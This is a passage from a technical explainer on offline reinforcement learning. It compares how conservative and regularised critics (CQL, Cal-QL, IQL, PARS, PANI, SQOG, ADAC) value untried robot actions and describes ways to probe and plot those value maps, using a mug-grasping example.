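The map ranks both untried grips above the handle without the penalty and below it with the penalty. The rim is actually better than the handle and the base is worse, so each map ranks one of the two correctly, and the two errors add up to 0.7 in either case. An engineer who wants to avoid breaking the mug will prefer the map trained with the penalty, but it is no more accurate. It assigns 0.2 to both the rim grip, which works better than the demonstrators' grip, and the base grip, which nearly always fails.

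If the critic had been right about both grips beforehand, the penalty would have left 0.3 for the rim and −0.4 for the base. The map would still show that the rim is better than the base, but no longer that it is better than the handle. The analyst could add the 0.5 back only if the penalty were the same everywhere, and CQL's penalty differs from action to action. Rewards in this task are never negative, so no grip can have a negative return, and a value below zero, such as the −0.4, is a sign that something other than the data has lowered it.

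### Stopping the push at a reference value

Very low value estimates cause trouble when a robot moves from offline training to online practice. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained a CQL critic offline on a simulated pick-and-place task, then let the agent continue online from step 50,000. The critic's values were much lower than the true ones after offline training. When online practice began, they jumped and the success rate dropped. The success rate recovered only as the values reached the right scale.

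Suppose the policy's usual grip has an actual return of 0.8, but the critic estimates it at 0.1. The robot happens to try a clumsy grip that returns 0.4, and the new data raise that grip's estimate to 0.4. The clumsy grip now has the critic's highest estimate, so the policy switches to it.

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) changes one term of CQL. In place of E_π[Q(s, a)], it uses

E_π[ max( Q(s, a), V^μ(s) ) ],

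where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy, in practice the behaviour policy. Nakamoto and colleagues estimate it from recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Once Q(s, a) falls below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on Q, and the downward push stops. If the demonstrators averaged 0.5 in this state, the estimate for the usual grip should stay at about 0.5 or above, and the clumsy grip at 0.4 would not overtake it.

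On a map, this should leave a floor, with the values of actions that the policy favours levelling off near the demonstrators' average return in that state. A wide area of that colour therefore marks where the push stopped and is little evidence of what the actions there are worth. The floor will be uneven because a network can't hold every action's value exactly at that level.

Cal-QL beat the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports a later comparison on eight datasets from AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. After 300,000 steps of practice, Cal-QL averaged 64.8, below plain CQL's 68.7.

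Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the excess pessimism by combining the conservative loss with a multi-step target that makes fuller use of the recorded trajectories. The estimates then settle closer to the behaviour policy's value function. On a map of such a critic, a colour partly represents the return that would follow if the demonstrators, rather than the learned policy, took over after the action.

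### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, kept false values out of the training targets by never evaluating the critic on an unrecorded action. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), trains a second network V(s) alongside the critic, with two losses:

- for V: E_data[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)
- for Q: E_data[ (r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a))² ]

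The expression 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, the loss penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded actions. For two equally common actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, V is 0.5 at τ = 0.5 and 0.74 at τ = 0.9, and it approaches 0.8 as τ approaches 1. Kostrikov and colleagues use the separate network because applying the lopsided loss directly to the targets would also favour mediocre actions that had lucky outcomes.

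IQL uses V(s′) in its targets instead of the maximum Q over all actions, so an inflated value at an untried action can't enter a target directly. The policy imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q exceeds V, so it also depends little on the critic's values outside the data. On two datasets from AntMaze's large maze, IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5, while CQL scored 15.8 and 14.9.

Neither loss, however, has a term for unrecorded actions, which make up most of a value map. Their colours come only from the network's generalisation, so slopes that continue to the edge of the range are to be expected. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, measured how often an IQL critic gave a uniformly random action a higher value than the recorded one. On expert data, this happened 1.4% of the time for HalfCheetah but 42.5% of the time for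 Hopper. Many of the Hopper rankings are probably wrong, because random actions are unlikely to be better than an expert's that often.

IQL critics are still used, including to search beyond the recorded actions. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* uses one to steer its flow policies. It takes the critic's slope only at an estimate of the finished action, because out-of-distribution slopes give poor results.

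### Training on invented actions

A more recent approach is to train the critic on actions that nobody took, with targets that the method makes up. PARS does this with its penalty on physically impossible actions. Oh and Lee's own method, *penalised action noise injection* (PANI), uses noisy copies of recorded actions, and so does *smooth Q-function OOD generalisation* (SQOG), which Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, propose. Writing ã for the invented action and a for the recorded one, the methods differ as follows:

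| Method | Invented action ã | Target for Q(s, ã) |
|---|---|---|
| PARS | Far outside the robot's limits | The lowest possible return |
| PANI | a plus noise | y − ‖a − ã‖² |
| SQOG | a plus noise, at most 0.5 per component | The critic's current Q(s, a) |

**PARS.** The lowest possible return is r_min / (1 − γ), multiplied by the reward scale, where r_min is the smallest reward. For the mug it is 0. For a task with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, it is −100 before scaling. If torques are limited to between −1 and 1, PARS uses invented torques 100 to 200 times the limit, or 1,000 to 2,000 times. Scores were worse when the invented actions were closer to the allowed range, which suggests that the penalty then also affected the values of possible actions.

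A map that covers only possible torques leaves out the penalised actions and shows at most a slight downward tilt near the edge. If the estimate fell in a straight line from 0.7 at a torque of 1 to 0 at a torque of 100, the same slope would lower it by only 0.003 between torques of 0.6 and 1, which no colour scale would make visible. Even a tilt this small can move the maximum away from the edge, so with a PARS critic the position of the maximum is more informative than the shading.

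On the two datasets from AntMaze's hardest maze, Ultra, PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4, while the best of ten earlier methods scored 22.4 and 14.2. The penalty accounts for only part of this improvement, because PARS also uses layer normalisation and larger rewards. In the PARS paper, adding those two to IQL raised its score on one Ultra dataset from 13.3 to 36.6, and adding the penalty as well raised it only to 37.3. That small gain is consistent with IQL's training, which never evaluates an action that the penalty could correct.

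PANI replaces the ordinary critic loss with one that trains on noisy actions and lowers each target by the squared distance between the noisy action and the recorded one. Suppose a recorded elbow torque of 0.4 has a target of 0.6. If noise changes the torque to 0.9, the critic trains on 0.9 with a target of 0.6 − 0.5² = 0.35. The best fit at any action ã is a weighted average of y − ‖a − ã‖² over the recorded actions a and their targets y, with most of the weight on actions near ã. If the noise is narrow, this is roughly the target of the nearest recorded action minus the squared distance to it.

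The PANI map should therefore show a dome over each recorded action. Away from the data, it mostly shows distance from the recorded actions, which is a measure of support, and the true returns of untried actions do not affect it. Oh and Lee prove that the fitted critic is the exact Q-function of a modified problem, in which an untried action has the outcomes of nearby recorded actions minus the penalty.

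Their toy pictures illustrate the effect in two dimensions. The recorded actions lie on concentric rings in one dataset and along the arms of a pinwheel in the other. Each action is a dot coloured by its reward, and the background shows the learned values. PANI suppresses the high values in the gaps between the rings and between the arms. The pictures show rewards only at the dots, so a reader can't tell whether the high values in the gaps were wrong.

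The width of the noise also matters. In another of Oh and Lee's examples, the two recorded actions are −1 and 1, with rewards of 0 and 1. The modified problem gives an action of 0, halfway between them, a value of −0.5, whatever that action would really earn. If the two actions are equally common and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the formula puts the highest value at about 1.27 rather than at the recorded action 1, because the bad action at −1 still carries some weight at 1 but less weight farther out. Oh and Lee warn that wide noise can create high values far from the data in this way. They counter it by mixing many noise widths with some uniform noise over the whole range of actions.

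Across six datasets, PANI reduced the share of random actions that the critic valued above the recorded one from between 1.4% and 42.5% for IQL to between 0.1% and 4.2%. Oh and Lee call this share the probability of overestimation, but it only compares the critic's estimates with each other. Subtracting the squared distance during training would lower the share even if every random action were excellent.

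The returns are better evidence. On nine datasets for three simulated robots, TD3 with PANI averaged 90.2, compared with 72.1 for TD3+BC. The critic clearly led to better policies, but its value for any particular untried action could still be wrong.

The size of the penalty also depends on the units. For seven torques between −1 and 1, the squared distance from a recorded action to a random one averages at least 7/3, or about 2.3. For a chunk of 35 numbers, it averages at least 35/3, or about 11.7. Returns in the mug task never exceed 1, so unless the engineer rescaled the rewards, most of a PANI map for the arm would be negative.

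**SQOG** adds the term β (Q(s, a + η) − Q(s, a))², where η is noise added to the recorded action a and β is usually 0.5. The term treats Q(s, a) as a fixed target, so it changes only the value of the noisy action. This pulls the values of nearby actions towards the value of the recorded action, with no penalty for distance. The map should therefore show plateaus around the recorded actions, but the term doesn't control values beyond the reach of the noise. A flat, warm area around a good grip only repeats the estimate for that grip, so it adds no evidence that the neighbouring grips are good.

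Yao and colleagues restrict this copying to the convex hull of the data and a neighbourhood around it, where the change in the critic's value is bounded. To justify the copied values, they also have to show that the true value changes little between neighbouring actions. They derive this from the continuity of the network, which doesn't rule out abrupt changes in the true value. Noise of up to 0.5 can also shift each action component by a quarter of its range, which is a large change for a gripper.

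They compared the critic with real returns in a simulated double pendulum with a one-dimensional action. They took the two most frequent states in a dataset of a million samples, evaluated the critic at every 0.01 from −1 to 1, and measured the true values by running the policy from the same states and actions. In both states, the best actions lay in regions with little or no data. SQOG's estimates were close to the measured returns in most places, while TD3+BC's were badly off where data was scarce or missing. The copied values were mostly right here, but the test covered only two states of a task with a single motor.

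On twelve datasets for simulated robots, SQOG averaged 70.7 and TD3+BC 58.2.

### Letting some untried actions keep high values

A penalty that depends only on distance or frequency can't separate the rim grip from the base grip. Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate such actions by predicting where each one leads. Their method, Advantage-based Diffusion Actor-Critic (ADAC), first learns three things from the dataset: a model of the behaviour policy, a value function V for states, and a model that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The *advantage* of an action a is then

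A(a|s) = V(predicted next state after a) − the κ-quantile of V after 25 actions sampled from the behaviour policy.

With κ = 0.75, an action has a positive advantage if it leads to a better state than about three quarters of the sampled actions do. Suppose the next state must be worth more than 0.6 to meet this condition for the mug, and the models predict a value of 0.8 after the rim grip and 0.1 after the base grip, both untried. The advantages are 0.2 and −0.5, so ADAC favours the rim grip and discourages the base grip.

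The advantage enters the critic through the target:

y = r + γ ( Q(s′, a′) + λ A(a′|s′) ),

where the policy chooses a′ and λ sets the strength. This target belongs to the recorded action that led to s′. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the recorded movement towards the mug gains about 0.2 if the policy then chooses the rim, and loses about 0.5 if it chooses the base. The values of the two grips themselves get no term of their own.

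Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a sketch of a critic that has a correct peak beyond the data. On a map, the formula should brighten recorded actions that lead to states with promising options and darken those that lead to states where the policy picks poor ones. It doesn't directly create a peak at an untried action, so any new peak there would have to come from generalisation. The paper bounds the total change at 2λR_max / (1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000λ, while no return in such a task can exceed 100, so it is too loose to be much help in predicting how far the colours may shift.

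ADAC also relies on its models being right about untried actions. The next-state model has to predict whether a mug held by the rim will slip, even though it learned only from grips on the handle. The advantage leaves out the immediate reward, so an action that incurs a large immediate penalty but reaches a good state would still count as favourable.

The clearest test used a maze in which a point moves from a start to a goal. Chen and colleagues collected 853 successful but slow trajectories, each at least 175 steps long, compared with about 142 for the shortest route. They trained ADAC and DQL, the same method without the advantage term, for 50,000 steps each and then ran each policy 300 times. Many of ADAC's runs went straight from the start to the goal, a route absent from the data, while DQL mostly kept to the three routes in the data. On six AntMaze datasets, ADAC averaged 80.6 and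 DQL 69.6.

The comparison with DQL is good evidence that the advantage term improved the policy. It is weaker evidence that ADAC identified good untried actions, because a policy can also shorten a route by joining pieces of recorded routes. Chen and colleagues compared the routes but not the critic's values, so the maze experiment doesn't show whether the critic assigned the right value to any single untried move.

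## Which actions should be evaluated around the behaviour policy?

Distance penalties, copied plateaus and slopes that continue to the torque limit all appear at actions missing from the recorded data. To see them, analysts have to compute the critic's values at such actions, and the errors they can find depend on which actions they choose. For example, adding random noise to a recorded grip may miss a false peak that an actor following the slope of Q would reach in a few steps.

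The dataset is little help in judging these values. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) points out that offline datasets typically contain only unperturbed actions, so they can't show whether a policy still works when its actions are perturbed.

### The perturbation procedure

A simple procedure starts from ordinary actions and moves away from them by known amounts:

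1. Fix one state s and the critic's weights.
2. Collect starting actions: the action recorded in s and, say, 20 samples from a model of the behaviour policy.
3. Put all coordinates on comparable scales, then add random noise of several sizes to each starting action, for example 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 per coordinate.
4. Bring any coordinate that has left the permitted range back inside it, and measure how far the action has actually moved.
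5. Compute Q(s, ã) for every perturbed action ã, and store it with the noise scale, the distance moved and the origin of the point. Do the same for the starting actions, with a noise scale of zero.

With 64 random draws at each scale, this gives 21 × 4 × 64 = 5,376 perturbed actions for one state, which takes trivial computation for a small critic. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) uses 64 draws in a similar diagnostic. It applies the same noise and clipping to both actions when comparing the critic's values for them, so that differences in the random draws can't favour one action. Using the same noise and clipping also makes sense when comparing two critics.

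An action's origin matters because a recorded action has a real outcome, unlike one sampled from a model. Many systems train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. Storing both estimates is useful because a false peak in only one critic will mostly disappear from the minimum.

### Why one recorded action is not enough

Since a continuous state hardly ever recurs, the analyst usually has only one recorded action for it, which can't show what else the demonstrators might have done. If one demonstrator carried a mug to the left of a lamp, adding noise to that action samples only the left-hand route. The right-hand route is equally well supported by the demonstrations, but it will look untried or not appear at all.

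A behaviour model is a generative model that takes a state and produces actions like those in the data for similar states. Offline reinforcement learning already uses such models to propose actions. For example, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ, 2019) samples candidate actions from a behaviour model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Evaluating a critic on the same samples shows its values across the range of plausible actions in one state.

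The model can be wrong, particularly when data are scarce. In *VGAS*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used five demonstrations per task to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On new arrangements of the objects, it generally reached for the correct object, but its sampled actions were scattered around the demonstrated ones and often missed slightly. An analyst who treated all of these samples as supported would overstate the range of actions the data cover. Comparing the model's samples with held-out demonstrations gives some idea of how reliable the samples are.

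### Noise scales and distance

Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of d coordinates moves an action by a typical distance of σ√d. The same setting of 0.1 therefore means very different things for a single action and for a long chunk:

| Action | Numbers | Typical distance at σ = 0.1 | Range covering 95% of samples | σ needed for a distance of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 7 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 | 0.1 |
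| Five-step chunk | 35 | 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.73 | 0.045 |
| Fifty-step chunk | 350 | 1.87 | 1.73 to 2.01 | 0.014 |

The last row describes the chunks that Xu and colleagues used for their longest tasks, which had 50 steps of seven numbers each. The samples for such a chunk form a thin shell around the recorded chunk, with almost none close to it. A cloud made with one noise scale therefore misses the region between the recorded chunk and the shell, and several scales are needed to fill it.

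*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* measures distance differently, dividing the squared distance by the number of coordinates before taking the square root. Noise of 0.1 then gives a distance of about 0.1 in any number of dimensions. This measure is suitable for comparing how much each motor command changes, while the undivided distance is the relevant one for bounds such as the one Li, Zhan and colleagues proved. Each plot needs a label identifying which distance it uses.

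Neither distance is zero for normal behaviour. If two demonstrators' actions vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.14 per coordinate. A perturbed action that differs from a recorded one by this much may therefore be ordinary.

Action coordinates with different units also need rescaling. If an action contains a hand position in metres and an angle in radians, noise of 0.1 shifts the hand by 10 centimetres, enough to miss the mug's handle, but turns it by less than six degrees. Dividing each coordinate by its permitted range makes them more comparable. Dividing by the standard deviation in the data is another option, but it works badly for a coordinate that hardly varied. If nobody twisted the wrist, one unit of noise is a tiny twist, and any useful twist counts as a very large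 distance.

Action coordinates with equal ranges can still differ in how much they affect the outcome. Xu and colleagues train with a squared distance that gives the three position coordinates a weight of 5 and the three orientation coordinates and the gripper a weight of 1, because position errors matter more for manipulation. This is a judgement about the task, and a different task might need different weights.

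### What clipping does to the samples

Clipping sets any torque above 1 to 1 and any torque below −1 to −1. If the recorded torque is 0.95 and the noise is 0.1, about 31% of the perturbed torques are clipped to 1. If the recorded torque is already 1, half of them are, and the typical change falls from 0.1 to 0.07. The action then moves less than the noise setting implies, so the procedure measures the distance after clipping.

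Clipping piles up samples at the limits of the action range, which can easily mislead someone reading a map. In the PARS paper's measurements, the critics' highest values also lay close to those limits. The density of a cluster of bright points there reflects only how often the noise crossed the limit, but a reader may mistake it for strong evidence in favour of full power.

One alternative is to redraw the noise until the action is within its limits. Redrawing the whole vector fails for long chunks. With noise of 0.5 around the centre of the range, a seven-number action stays inside about 72% of the time, but a 350-number chunk does so about once in 12 million attempts. Redrawing only the out-of-range coordinates avoids both this problem and the pile-up, but a coordinate that starts at its limit can then only move inwards. If the robot's own controller clips its commands, clipping is more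 faithful, because the arm moves the same way for a command of 1.08 as for a command of 1.

### Smooth noise for action chunks

Adding independent noise to every number in a chunk produces jerky movements. If a demonstrator's commands change by about 0.02 from one step to the next, independent noise of 0.1 adds jumps of about 0.14. No person with a joystick or ordinary controller would move the arm like that. A low value for such a chunk may be correct, but we can learn little from it about a slightly different way of reaching for the mug.

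Jerky noise, which is drawn independently at each step, also largely cancels out. Suppose each command moves the hand along one axis and the movements add up over 50 steps. Independent noise of 0.1 per step shifts the final position by about 0.1 × √50 = 0.7 units. A single random offset of the same typical size, repeated at every step, shifts it by 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, about seven times as far, even though the two disturbances are equally large as vectors.

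To make smooth noise, the analyst can draw random values at a few moments in the chunk, join them with a smooth curve and rescale the curve to the desired size. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied 31 smooth perturbations to each policy chunk of eight steps, with seven numbers per step, and ran the perturbed chunks in a simulator.

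Another way to get plausible chunks is to combine existing ones. Xu and colleagues train their critic on a mixture that includes demonstrations with Gaussian noise, demonstrations cut short, and weighted averages of a demonstration and a chunk proposed by the policy. An average of two smooth chunks is also smooth, but it can be a bad movement, like the average of the routes to the left and right of the lamp. Such averages are therefore useful for testing whether the critic assigns low values to bad movements that lie between good ones.

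Independent noise is still useful because an actor that follows the critic's gradient can produce jerky action chunks. A false peak in the critic at such a chunk could therefore affect the actor's behaviour. Results for the two kinds of noise belong in separate plots.

The analyst should also know how much of a chunk the robot executes. In Xu and colleagues' system, it executes only the first 20 steps before choosing a new chunk. With a 50-step chunk, the critic takes 350 numbers as input, but the robot never executes the last 210. Noise in those numbers can change the estimate without changing anything the robot does before it chooses again. Perturbing the first 20 steps separately distinguishes this effect from the critic's response to actions the robot will execute.

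### Other ways to choose actions

Gaussian noise is a good test of whether values near the data change too fast or hardly at all. Other sampling methods expose different errors:

| Method | Where the samples lie | Errors it can expose | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Around the starting actions | Implausible changes close to the data | Narrow peaks and distant ones |
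| Uniform sampling | Mostly far from the data | Broad areas of false high value | Details near the data and in the corners |
| Learned policy | Where the policy now acts | Overestimates that already affect behaviour | Peaks the policy hasn't found |
| Partly denoised samples | Between random noise and finished actions | False preferences among unfinished actions | Effects of noise alone |
| Steps along the critic's gradient | Uphill from the starting actions | Nearby peaks, even very narrow ones | Peaks beyond a valley |

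**Uniform sampling** draws each coordinate evenly from its whole range. For seven torques between −1 and 1, a uniform sample has roughly one chance in 300,000 of landing within 0.26 of a particular action well inside the range, and one in ten million of having all seven torques within 0.1 of a limit. Uniform samples therefore rarely land near the corners, where a critic that extrapolates in a straight line has its highest value. A seven-number action has only 128 corners, so the analyst can evaluate them all.

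**Samples from the learned policy** are more relevant to what the robot will do. An older experiment shows that the choice of actions can also matter a lot in training. In *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained several critics together and added a term that pushed their estimates apart at out-of-distribution actions. The policy then used the lowest estimate, so disagreement made it cautious. On nine datasets for simulated robots, they drew those actions either uniformly or from the policy in training. The average scores work out at 15.0 with uniform sampling and 95.7 with policy sampling. Without the extra term, the average was 39.7, so applying it at uniform actions was worse than leaving it out.

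Yu and colleagues report that with uniform sampling, values on the HalfCheetah and Walker datasets were overestimated and eventually diverged. They argue that policy sampling makes the critics pessimistic around the actions that enter the training targets. This supports checking the policy's own actions, but the experiment compared ways of training a critic and didn't measure which samples reveal more errors in a trained one. Policy samples also change during training, and a policy may move to a new false peak after another thousand updates.

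**Partly denoised samples** are unfinished actions, which an analyst gets by stopping a diffusion or flow model before it has removed all the noise. Song, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Hume*, generate candidate chunks in this way, stop them at different known noise levels and choose the one with the highest critic value. Their flow model learns from mixtures of the form

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where A is a recorded chunk, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished chunk.

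At τ = 0.9, a recorded command of 0.8 becomes 0.72 plus noise of 0.1, so the sample is both noisier and closer to zero. If the critic assigns it a lower value, either change could be the cause, and only a comparison with ordinary Gaussian noise can show which.

An unfinished chunk can also change after the critic scores it. In Song and colleagues' system, a second, faster network continues to denoise the chosen chunk before the robot moves, so a high value for a noisy chunk doesn't necessarily mean that the noisy movement itself would succeed. *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) gives its critic the denoising step as an additional input and scores finished actions at step 0. An analyst who entered 0 for an unfinished action would evaluate a different quantity from the one that guides the denoising.

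**Steps along the critic's gradient** search for high values directly. From a starting action a₀, the analyst repeats

aₖ₊₁ = clip( aₖ + h g / ‖g‖ ), with g = ∇ₐQ(s, aₖ),

where g is the slope of Q with respect to the action and h is the length of each step. Dividing by ‖g‖ keeps that length the same on steep and gentle slopes.

Over short distances, this search changes the estimate far more than random noise does. Suppose the slope has length 1. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate typically changes the estimate by about 0.1, whether the action has seven numbers or 350, because most of the noise is at right angles to the slope. Moving the same total distance straight uphill raises the estimate by about 0.26 with seven numbers and 1.87 with 350. A long chunk can therefore look stable under random noise even though a small, well-chosen change would raise its value a lot. The search shows that such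 a change exists but not how common such changes are, because it selects for high values.

The slope of the value function may vary greatly between critics. *RankQ* (2026) tracks the slope's largest component and its spread during training on a robot cube-stacking task. During offline training, CQL and Cal-QL had much steeper slopes than the paper's own method, and CQL had the largest spikes. The spikes later shrank, so a plot made at one point in training may not resemble one made later. Where slopes are steep, the analyst needs smaller steps and smaller-scale noise, or the samples will miss whole peaks.

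A search that climbs Q can also stop at a local maximum. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with three actors that each proposed an action, and the agent took the one with the highest Q. Performance fell markedly when they removed the two additional actors and kept the critic, so the remaining actor had been missing better actions. They add that randomly sampling around one actor's choice does not improve on it much when actions have many dimensions.

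Their remedy suggests a way to continue the search. Once an actor has found an action a† with value Q(s, a†), the next actor climbs a modified function

Ψ(s, a) = max( Q(s, a), Q(s, a†) ).

This raises every value below the known peak to that peak's level, so lower peaks disappear. It also removes the slope there, so Jain and colleagues had to train smooth approximations of Ψ to guide the actors. For inspection, it is easier to start the ordinary search from many actions, including samples from the behaviour model, and keep every peak it finds.

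### One state or many

When all the actions on a map share one state, any differences in value come from the actions. Pooling actions from many states lets the states affect the values too. Because of discounting, an arm that will shelve the mug in 50 steps has a much higher return than one that needs 100, so its action will be much brighter even if both actions are the best available in their states. A bright cluster on a pooled map could just be a collection of movements made near the shelf.

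The same action can appear twice with different colours because its usefulness depends on the state. Closing the gripper helps when the handle is between its fingers but is useless a moment earlier. Jeong and colleagues more accurately predicted how a chunk would move the mugs in their simulator when they let the chunk's effect depend on the state.

Yu and colleagues plotted their critics' uncertainty for state-action pairs from many states on a single plane. The familiar points came from a dataset of partly trained agents, and the out-of-distribution points came from expert data. The expert points can be unusual because of their states, their actions or both, so high uncertainty there doesn't show how the critics treat an untried action in a familiar state.

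Pooling is still useful for finding out whether a pattern in one state is typical. For that purpose, the analyst can subtract the value of the recorded action in the same state and study

Δ = Q(s, ã) − Q(s, a).

Subtracting the recorded action's value from each candidate action's value removes most of the effect of being near the shelf. But if the recorded action was poor or its value is inflated, every difference for that state shifts. Subtracting the average value of several actions sampled from the behaviour model instead makes the result less dependent on one action.

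### Value against perturbation size

A plot of Δ against the distance moved should accompany any map. Projecting many-dimensional actions onto a plane can put a large perturbation next to a small one, while the plot keeps the true distance on one axis. For each noise scale, it can show the median Δ, the spread, and the share of perturbed actions that have a higher critic value than the starting action. Points from different sampling methods need different marks, since gradient steps will lie above random noise at the same distance.

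A value curve that rises all the way to the action limits suggests extrapolation. A flat curve may mean that small changes to the action don't matter, or that training gave nearby actions the recorded action's value, as SQOG does. If the median value falls while a few points rise sharply, the critic has isolated peaks that an average would hide.

A smooth decline may come from a penalty built into the critic's training target rather than from rewards. For most of their tasks, Xu and colleagues lower the target for a perturbed chunk by 5 times its weighted squared distance from the demonstration, averaged over the steps. With noise of scale σ per coordinate and no clipping, the weights add up to 19, so the expected reduction is 5 × 19σ² = 95σ². That is 0.24 at a noise scale of 0.05, 0.95 at 0.1 and 3.8 at 0.2. A measured curve that closely follows these numbers mostly reflects the penalty.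 The penalty is also the same for jerky and smooth noise of the same size, although smooth noise can move the hand seven times as far from its demonstrated position.

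## How are many-dimensional actions drawn on a plane, and what is lost?

A plot of value against distance shows how far an action has moved but not in which direction. To see whether a high value belongs to a firmer grip or a twisted wrist, analysts place the actions on a plane and colour them by the critic's estimates. The arm's action has seven numbers and the plane only two coordinates, so every picture leaves something out. A slice omits every action off the chosen plane, while a projection includes all the sampled actions but may put very different ones in the same place.

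### Slices

A slice starts from one action a₀ and two directions u and v, which are vectors with as many numbers as the action:

a(x, y) = a₀ + x u + y v

Each pixel (x, y) corresponds to one action, and its colour shows the critic's exact output for that action. If u and v have length 1 and are perpendicular, distances in the picture equal distances between actions.

The simplest slices vary two joints and hold the other five at their recorded torques. The axes then have physical units, so an engineer can see, for example, that more elbow torque lowers the value. Seven joints make 21 pairs, which fit on one page, but a five-step chunk has 595 pairs and a fifty-step chunk has 61,075. Even plotting every pair would miss a false peak that appears only when three joints change together.

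*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) used random directions instead. Its main test problem was balancing a pendulum for 100 time steps, so each point in the space was a sequence of 100 torques, much like a long action chunk. A simulator calculated the true cost of each sequence. Different random planes through the best sequence gave pictures that varied in detail but had the same overall structure, with several separate low points and a long, narrow valley.

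Random slices can also hide peaks. Hämäläinen and colleagues illustrate this with a function that has one peak at (1, 1, …, 1) and another, 80% as high, at (−1, −1, …, −1). A random plane through the first peak tends to pass farther from the second as the number of dimensions grows. With seven dimensions and a plane at a typical angle, the second peak's height on the plane is below 0.001, which is too low to see on a colour scale.

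A random plane also makes steep slopes look shallower. On average, it captures about √(2/d) of the critic's slope, where d is the number of action dimensions. That is 53% for seven dimensions and 8% for 350, so a random slice through a long action chunk can look flat even if the critic's value rises steeply in another direction.

Except for the number of peaks, the features visible on a slice belong to the function itself. If the function has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere, so does every slice through it, and a slice never looks more elongated than the function is. But a plane can cut a single banana-shaped region twice, producing two bright spots that are connected outside the picture. When the function is a learned critic, a peak on the slice reflects the critic's estimates, which may be wrong about how well those actions work on the robot.

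Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest choosing the directions in which the function curves most and least. They note that finding these directions takes a lot of computation for a policy network with millions of weights. For a critic whose action consists of seven torques, it takes only a 7 × 7 matrix of second derivatives. In a ReLU critic those derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the analyst would have to estimate the curvature from the critic's values at actions a small but finite distance apart.

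Random slices can look alike and still all miss the important feature. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) drew slices through a policy's weights, and the pictures looked similar across random seeds. For a simulated reaching task, a rugged surface coincided with poor learning. For a simulated walker, two ways of controlling the joints gave nearly identical surfaces, yet the walker learned much better with one of them.

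### Slices through chosen actions

An analyst who already suspects certain actions can draw the plane through them. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.utils.visualizer* (2021), part of the ALF reinforcement-learning library, contains a function for this. The user supplies three actions as the upper-left, upper-right and lower-left corners of the picture, and the function computes the fourth:

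lower right = upper right + lower left − upper left

The function then interpolates actions between the corners on a grid (20 × 20 by default) and evaluates the critic at all 400 points. Only the actions are interpolated, so each value is an exact network output. In the usage example, the function varies the first two numbers of a four-number action, holds the other two at zero and plots the lowest estimate from several critics.

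For the mug, the three corners could be the demonstrator's grip on the handle, the learned policy's current grip, and the end point of a search along the critic's gradient. The picture would show whether a region of lower values separates them. It would provide little evidence of how common high values are, because the analyst chose the plane to include some.

The fourth corner can fall outside the action limits. If the elbow torque is −0.4 at the upper left and 0.7 at the two neighbouring corners, it is 1.8 at the lower right, beyond the limit of 1. The function doesn't clip the torque, so part of the picture would show values for torques that the motor can't produce. A square picture also distorts distances if the three chosen actions don't form a right angle.

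*POISE* (2026), which introduces a way of training critics that lead to smoother robot movements, uses a line instead of a plane and repeats it over time. At step t of a test run the line is

a(y) = clip( aₜ + (y − v·aₜ) v, −1, 1 ),

where aₜ is the action that the robot executed and v is the direction in which its executed actions varied most during the plotted steps. The critic is evaluated at 121 values of y. Placing the lines for successive steps side by side gives a picture with time along one axis and y along the other.

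For ordinary TD3 critics, these pictures had several ridges of high value, and the highest point jumped from one ridge to another between steps. On Hopper, it moved by 0.48 per step on average. The critic trained with the paper's method had a single ridge, and its highest point moved by 0.13.

The line passes through a new executed action at every step, so a ridge may shift because the line has moved or because the state has changed. Clipping also bends the line wherever one torque reaches its limit. The direction in which the robot moves most may not be the one to which the critic is most sensitive. Two slices through the same action can look very different, because the critic can curve much more sharply in one direction than in another. *POISE* compares these curvatures at states where the critic curves downwards in every direction. The typical ratio of the strongest to the weakest was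 8 for ordinary critics on Hopper and 27 on a two-legged walker.

### Principal component analysis

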